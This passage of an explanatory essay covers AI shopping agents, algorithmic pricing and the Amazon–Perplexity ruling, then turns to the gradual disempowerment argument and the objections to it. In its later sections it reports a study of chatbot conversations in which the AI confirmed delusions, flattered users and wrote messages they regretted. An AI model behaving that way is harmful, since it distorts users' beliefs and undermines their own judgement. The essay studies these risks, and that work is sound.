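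Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn. But two stations might have bought software from the same supplier, and the researchers had to guess which stations were using it. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it can't show exactly how.

Shopping agents could push prices back down by comparing more sellers than a person would. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the pricing programs captured 85 per cent of the possible extra profit when two companies competed and 56 per cent when four did. Shopping agents would lower prices less if they behaved like those in Bansal and colleagues' market, most of which contacted only a few businesses and often took the first offer.

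### Rewriting listings and blocking agents

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by writing for agents. They gave a second AI system a picture of the shop and each product's sales figures, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 shopping trials with the new description.

When one of eight sellers rewrote its product description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. If all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, much of the gain might cancel out, and each would have to keep rewriting just to maintain its share.

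Other companies have tried to keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. In August a federal appeals court overturned the order, in the first ruling at that level on how the US computer-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

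The decision depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Comet runs on the shopper's computer and opens Amazon's page like any other browser. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity, which tells it what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the shopper was the one entering Amazon's computers, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" under the law.

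That reasoning may not cover every agent. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so a court might decide that OpenAI, not the user, is visiting the shop. McCarthy reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the judges said they were not creating general rules for agents. They also noted that Amazon could still restrict access through the terms its customers accept. Such restrictions could move the risk from Perplexity to the shopper, who might lose her account for using an assistant.

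Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer human visitors, since it sells advertising and the agents in Allouah and colleagues' tests penalized products for being sponsored. But websites also need some power to refuse software. In a comment on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says they need it to defend against hostile attacks but will also claim more of it than they should. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The rest of the case went back to the lower court.

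### How agents differ from the earlier systems

Trading programs, feeds and warehouse software each do a narrow job, while a personal agent can do many. Muse and Dots can reach emails, logins and calendars, as Parvez notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026), so one agent might choose a woman's groceries, book her dentist and answer her landlord. If it tends to accept the first offer, she may pay too much for many things. The agents of millions of other people would have the same habit if they ran on the same model. Their choices would probably be less alike than those in the mock shop, because the agents there knew nothing about the person they were shopping for.

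Agents can also do the adapting that people used to do. Uber drivers spent years learning which trips to refuse, and creators compared notes on what a ranking rewarded. An agent could test hundreds of descriptions or offers without its owner learning anything about the market. This would save people much tedious work, but it would also change what companies learn. Alibaba improved its packing software by studying when packers overruled it. If a shop instead retrains its recommender system on purchases by agents, a model's tendency to choose one watch will look like public demand, and manufacturers may make more watches like it.

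Each round of adaptation could be much faster. French newspapers needed months to respond to Instagram's new ranking. A seller's agent could rewrite a listing the same afternoon a new model came out, and buyers' agents would respond to the new text at once. A company could slow this down by asking the agent's owner to approve each purchase. Anthropic left this step out of Project Deal and said it didn't recommend omitting it in the real world. But someone who approves forty small purchases a week may stop reading them, and approval doesn't slow changes to the listings and prices her agent responds to.

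An agent can protect its user from some of this. It can ignore a countdown clock, read the small print and compare prices on sites she would never have visited. She no longer has to learn how a shop ranks its products, but she now depends on how the agent ranks them, which is harder to see because it may show her only the result. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. Muse is free, so some of this money may have to come from sellers, whose interests differ from the user's.

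For now, a shopper can usually stop using her agent, since she can still visit the shop herself and rival companies want her as a customer. Leaving will be harder once an agent has years of her preferences and is connected to all her accounts, unless she can take these with her. Agents are already an environment for sellers to some extent, since a change in somebody else's model can affect their sales whether or not they use an agent themselves.

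Shoppers could come to need agents, as the Mexican families came to need a mortician, if sellers stop serving people directly. A restaurant that takes most of its orders from agents has little reason to keep its online menu up to date or pay someone to answer the telephone. Diners might then need an agent to find out what is on the menu.

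## Do these cases support the argument that people could gradually lose influence?

A diner who needs an agent to read the menu still has money the restaurant wants, and she has it mostly because somebody pays her to work. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen to people's influence if companies and governments no longer needed them to work.

### The six claims

Their argument has six steps:

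1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by doing the work and thinking that these systems depend on.
3. If the systems come to depend less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
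5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even struggle to survive.

The second claim distinguishes explicit from implicit influence. People use explicit influence deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or refuse to work for it. They have implicit influence without intending to. For example, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas get coffee to a customer because she can pay for it, and she can pay because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

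Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more than elections, and that it is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence". The closest example they give is a state that lives on oil revenue. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone else, and ordinary citizens tend to have less say.

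Much explicit influence depends on implicit influence. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the company needs the customers' money. The law gives people a vote whether or not they are useful, but a government that didn't need its citizens' work would have less reason to act on their votes.

The third, fourth and fifth claims make predictions that the history of trading, recommendation and logistics can test, at least roughly. That history can't test the sixth claim, and the first two claims mostly describe how societies work now. In a follow-up to Kulveit and colleagues, one co-author lists powerful recommendation algorithms among the parallels that someone should study.

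### Did people lose leverage where machines replaced them?

The specialists on the New York trading floor fit the third claim well. Investors had to trade through these few people, who could charge high prices. The specialists lost that power when programs could do the same job more cheaply.

The order of events is more complicated than the claim suggests, though. In 2005, regulators stopped protecting quotes that a person had to accept by hand, and the floor's share of trading then fell quickly. The floor's weak position under the new rules therefore helped cause its replacement, and its replacement also weakened its position.

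Investors mostly gained from automated trading. They still supplied the money, many firms competed for their orders, and trading became cheaper. Automation weakened the people it replaced but helped the investors who had been paying them. For the gradual disempowerment argument to hold, replacement would have to spread much further, until most people had no wages to spend.

Delivery companies still need riders, and this sometimes gives riders leverage, as when Meituan matched a rival's promise of social insurance. Video creators have less leverage. YouTube shares revenue with them because it needs their videos, but it can change the terms without asking them.

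Amazon's pickers have leverage only when many of them act together, and automation can reduce that leverage long before it replaces them all. Suppose a strike by all the pickers in a warehouse stops $1 million of sales a day. If robots later pick half the orders, the same strike would stop only $500,000.

These cases support a modest version of the third claim. People lose leverage when a company can do without their work, but being needed doesn't give them leverage if they can't move to a rival or organise. The comparison is rough because Chinese riders and New York specialists differ in many ways besides how easy they are to replace, including their pay and the laws that apply to them.

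### Did software pursue old incentives harder?

Companies wanted fast deliveries, attention and high prices long before they had software to pursue them. If the fourth claim is right, better software should get them more of these things, even when this harms people.

Several cases fit this argument. Chinese delivery platforms shortened their time limits, and data from riders who broke traffic rules probably helped them do so. Facebook's 2018 ranking could reward an angry comment as much as a friendly one, and some political parties told the company that they attacked opponents more as a result. German petrol stations with a single nearby rival earned higher margins once both used pricing software.

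Share trading is a partial exception. Market makers have always preferred wide spreads, but spreads narrowed after programs took over, because many firms were competing for the same orders. This competition protected investors from wide spreads, but it also created the incentive for the speed race, which adds to investors' costs.

Competition is only part of the problem, as the co-author's follow-up to Kulveit and colleagues points out. A video platform with no rivals could still gain by making its viewers' tastes easier to satisfy.

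Operators also removed some harmful incentives themselves. Facebook eventually stopped giving points for angry emojis, and Uber changed its surge pricing. Staff at both companies had noticed the problem and could change the software. The claim is only that AI may follow bad incentives more effectively. The cases support this, but they don't show that operators always fail to correct bad incentives.

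### Did economic power shape the rules?

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the fifth claim with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies have tried something similar in several of these cases. Amazon is disputing the meaning of "quota" in several American states. Citadel Securities sued the SEC for approving an order type that made speed less valuable. Stock exchanges earn money from the speed race, and no major exchange has made frequent auctions its main way of trading.

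But Citadel lost, a Dutch court ruled against Meta, and the Chinese government got delivery companies to relax their deadlines. None of these companies needed AI to fight regulation, any more than tobacco companies did. So these disputes are weak evidence that automation has made economic power more useful in politics.

Some European parties told Facebook's researchers that they had shifted their policies to do better on the platform. If they did, a ranking decision meant to keep people using Facebook affected what governments might do, without anyone having to lobby for it.

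### Giving up a skill before machines take it over

People may stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can help bring about what people expected. If fewer students learn to program, companies have fewer programmers to choose from and more reason to use AI.

The number of undergraduates studying computer and information science at American four-year colleges fell 8.1 per cent in the 2025–26 academic year, from 659,700 to 606,100, according to DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026), an AI-written news brief. Students don't seem to be avoiding college altogether, since total undergraduate enrolment was 0.6 per cent higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

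This looks like anticipatory disinvestment, but nobody has established that AI caused it. Students may be reacting to the current job market, since companies have slowed their hiring of junior developers, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). Some of the fall may also be a correction after years of very fast growth. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, still nearly twice the 2015 number. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability, limits on federal loans for graduate students and uncertainty about AI among the pressures on enrolment generally.

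Employers can also stop investing in people's skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing junior staff with AI threatens the supply of experts, whose judgement companies still need to check and maintain what AI produces. A single company that stops training juniors can hire experienced people from its rivals, but if all companies stop, there will eventually be nobody to hire.

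Even if AI caused the whole fall in computing enrolment, a student who chooses nursing or electrical engineering instead has given up on only one kind of work and will still have skills that employers want. The argument that people could gradually lose influence would hold only if they ran out of such alternatives.

### When does adaptation become disempowerment?

People can adapt to a system without losing any influence that matters to them. To tell whether they have lost such influence, it helps to ask whether they can still change the system's goals, whether they can leave, and whether they share its gains.

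| Group | Can they change its goals? | Can they leave? | Do they share the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investors | Only those of their own programs | They can change brokers and venues, but hardly avoid programs | Mostly, through cheaper trading |
| Social media users | No | Yes, but they may miss out socially | Yes, though many would prefer that everyone quit |
| Video creators | No | Yes, if they can find an audience elsewhere | Some do, on terms the platform can change |
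| Warehouse pickers | No | Only by leaving the job | Unclear; robots brought fewer severe injuries but more minor ones |
| British Uber drivers | No | Yes, if other work pays enough | Their share of fares fell after 2023 |

The column on goals is less alarming when compared with what people could do before. A warehouse worker in 1980 didn't set her employer's goals either, and newspaper readers didn't choose the front page. Disempowerment means losing influence, so a group that never had any can't have lost it to software. Floor traders clearly did lose some. Pickers who stand at a robotic workstation have less control over their pace than those who walk the aisles with a cart, and British drivers can no longer predict their pay as well as they could. It is harder to judge whether viewers lost influence, because a feed offers far more choice than television did but also determines more of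 what they watch.

Whether people share in the gains from automation is partly separate from whether they keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. A pensioner whose fund trades more cheaply is better off but has no more say over the market.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. None of the groups in the table meets this standard, since legislatures can still change the rules for all these systems. That remedy is much more realistic for some groups than for others. California has had a warehouse quota law since 2022, but it isn't clear whether it has slowed the pace of work for any pickers.

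### The case for resilience

An optimist could read the same evidence as showing that people have coped rather well. Fund managers learned to hide their orders. Uber drivers learned which trips to refuse, and YouTube creators found paying supporters on Patreon when advertising became less reliable. Podcast speakers picked up "delve" from ChatGPT, directly or indirectly, and dropped it within about two years.

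If people are gradually losing influence, each change in the system should leave them slightly worse off even after they adapt, whereas resilient people should recover their income or freedom each time. Few studies follow the same people for long enough to tell, and those that come closest have mixed results. The creators on Patreon seem to have ended up better off, but British Uber drivers earned less after the 2023 pricing change, and Italian members of parliament recovered only part of their Facebook audience.

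Individual success can also hide a collective loss. A rider who runs a red light protects his own pay but may help shorten every rider's time limit, so it would be odd to call his behavior resilience.

### Is it bad to hand decisions to AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning it does what people want. Human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control might be a serious mistake.

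Share trading gives this objection some support, since programs do the specialists' old job more cheaply and few investors would want to go back. But most of the software in these cases already did roughly what its owner wanted, and much of the harm fell on other people. Amazon's scanners time workers as Amazon intends, and the program that sold futures during the Flash Crash followed its instructions. Whether a handover is good therefore depends on whose wishes the AI follows. A delivery company's software could be perfectly aligned with the company and still leave riders too little time to stop at traffic lights.

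The notes also question whether people as a whole would lose economic power. If AI does all the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $60 and owners get $40. If wages fall to zero, the owners get all $100. People as a group receive as much as before, but someone who lived on her wages has no income unless the government taxes the owners and pays her.

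Kulveit and colleagues warn that this solution would make people depend on the state just when the state had stopped depending on their work and taxes. But while voters still have both jobs and votes, they could demand a tax on a few very rich owners.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that AI is much more likely to concentrate power in a few people's hands than to take it from everybody. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The three systems fit this view better than a loss of power by all humans, because a company's owners and managers kept control of each one. That may be little comfort to warehouse pickers, who gain no say in how a warehouse is run just because a few people still control it.

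### Can the problems wait until they appear?

The same notes suggest leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual process should give people time to understand what is going wrong, and they could use powerful AI to help fix it. The response to the Flash Crash is encouraging because exchanges introduced new trading pauses within weeks.

But everybody in the market saw the Flash Crash happen, and it was over in half an hour. Responses to slower problems took longer. BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about its new ranking in 2018, but Facebook didn't reduce the boost it gave to health and civic posts until spring 2020. Most EU countries missed a two-year deadline for adopting the rules on platform work.

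Waiting can also make a problem harder to undo. People who tried X's ranked feed began to follow different accounts, and switching back wouldn't undo that. Across a whole economy, people would have far more habits and investments to reverse.

### Would people with honest advice give control away?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that people in charge of companies and governments would not gradually lose influence. They could ask an AI system whether a planned change would make them lose power, and if it honestly answered yes, they would choose a different plan. They would not need to be public-spirited or reach an agreement with rivals, because each of them has a selfish reason to stay in control.

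One reply is that a cautious company might lose to a less cautious rival. Suppose one company lets AI make all its decisions immediately, while the directors of another insist on approving each one. If approval takes a week and the market changes every hour, the second company may fail even though its directors understood the danger.

Trading firms have faced almost exactly this pressure for two decades. They gave up approving individual trades because no person can approve one in a millionth of a second. But their owners still choose what the programs are for, take the profits and can switch the programs off, which supports Greenblatt's argument. It is unclear whether owners could keep those powers if AI also became better than people at choosing the goals.

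Social media is a less reassuring comparison. Many students who used TikTok said they would prefer everyone on campus to quit, yet they kept using it because their friends were still there. An honest adviser could have told them little they didn't already know.

Greenblatt's argument also applies only to people who already have control. Good advice may help a chief executive keep her company, but a courier with equally good advice still has little influence.

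### What people ask of a chatbot

Honest advice helps only if people want it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 to study how people use an AI adviser. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A change in behaviour or the loss of a skill doesn't meet this definition by itself. Someone who navigates by satellite and has forgotten how to use the stars, for example, can still go where she wants.

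The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion, for example, counted as severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level.

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
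|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

The most serious cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort the user's view of reality. Some users sent a partner or relative messages written by Claude and regretted it, and a typical reaction was "It wasn't me." The true rates of such harm are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

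Users' ratings bear most directly on Greenblatt's argument. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true even when they had apparently come to believe something false, but they gave a thumbs-up much less often when they had acted against their values. People may therefore like a flattering adviser until they notice how it has harmed them, and a company that trained its chatbot on these ratings alone would risk making it worse.

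Companies don't have to train that way. The researchers tested a model that scores possible answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude's behaviour, the mix of people who give ratings, or their willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and because it treats each conversation separately, it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

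A badly judged message to a partner is a much smaller problem than a society losing control of its economy, but Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two could be connected. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it, and if they also let the AI's judgements replace their own, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose. Their data don't test this, and the low rates in software conversations suggest that, in software work at least, people don't yet commonly let AI's judgements replace their own.

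### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them. The scenarios show people mostly looking on, although in practice people organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly for limits on AI. Jedlička also doubts that Europe, China and the United States would all decline in the same way, because they regulate AI so differently.

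He thinks the greatest disruption might come from people's expectations of very advanced AI, before it arrives. This is plausible. In one experiment, people traded more calmly merely because a program might have been in the market, and students may now be choosing their degrees based on what they think AI will do.

The history of the three systems supports Jedlička's main point. Drivers logged off together, Instagram's users protested, political parties complained to Facebook, and courts and governments sometimes intervened.

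But Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and protests would work less well if employers could replace the strikers and governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract, but at a time when the studios still needed them to write scripts. Their success is an example of both corrective feedback and the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

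### Narrow systems with human owners

Trading programs, feeds and warehouse software each do a limited job, and their owners still need other people. A food delivery company that replaced every rider with a robot would still need paying customers. None of these systems removed people's implicit influence altogether, so they can't show what would happen if AI did. Personal agents do a wider range of work, but they have little history so far.

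The cases are also a biased sample. Researchers and journalists tend to write more about software that visibly changed people's behaviour than about software people got used to without trouble, which makes automation look worse than it is. But pickers who quit and creators who give up often disappear from the data, which makes automation look better than it is. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

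Oil states may be a better guide to how a government treats people whose taxes it doesn't need, and they haven't all developed in the same way. The follow-up to Kulveit and colleagues suggests studying Norway, which has a lot of oil but didn't become a typical oil state. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so even there the government depends on them. They had also been voting for generations when companies found the oil, so they could help decide who got the money.
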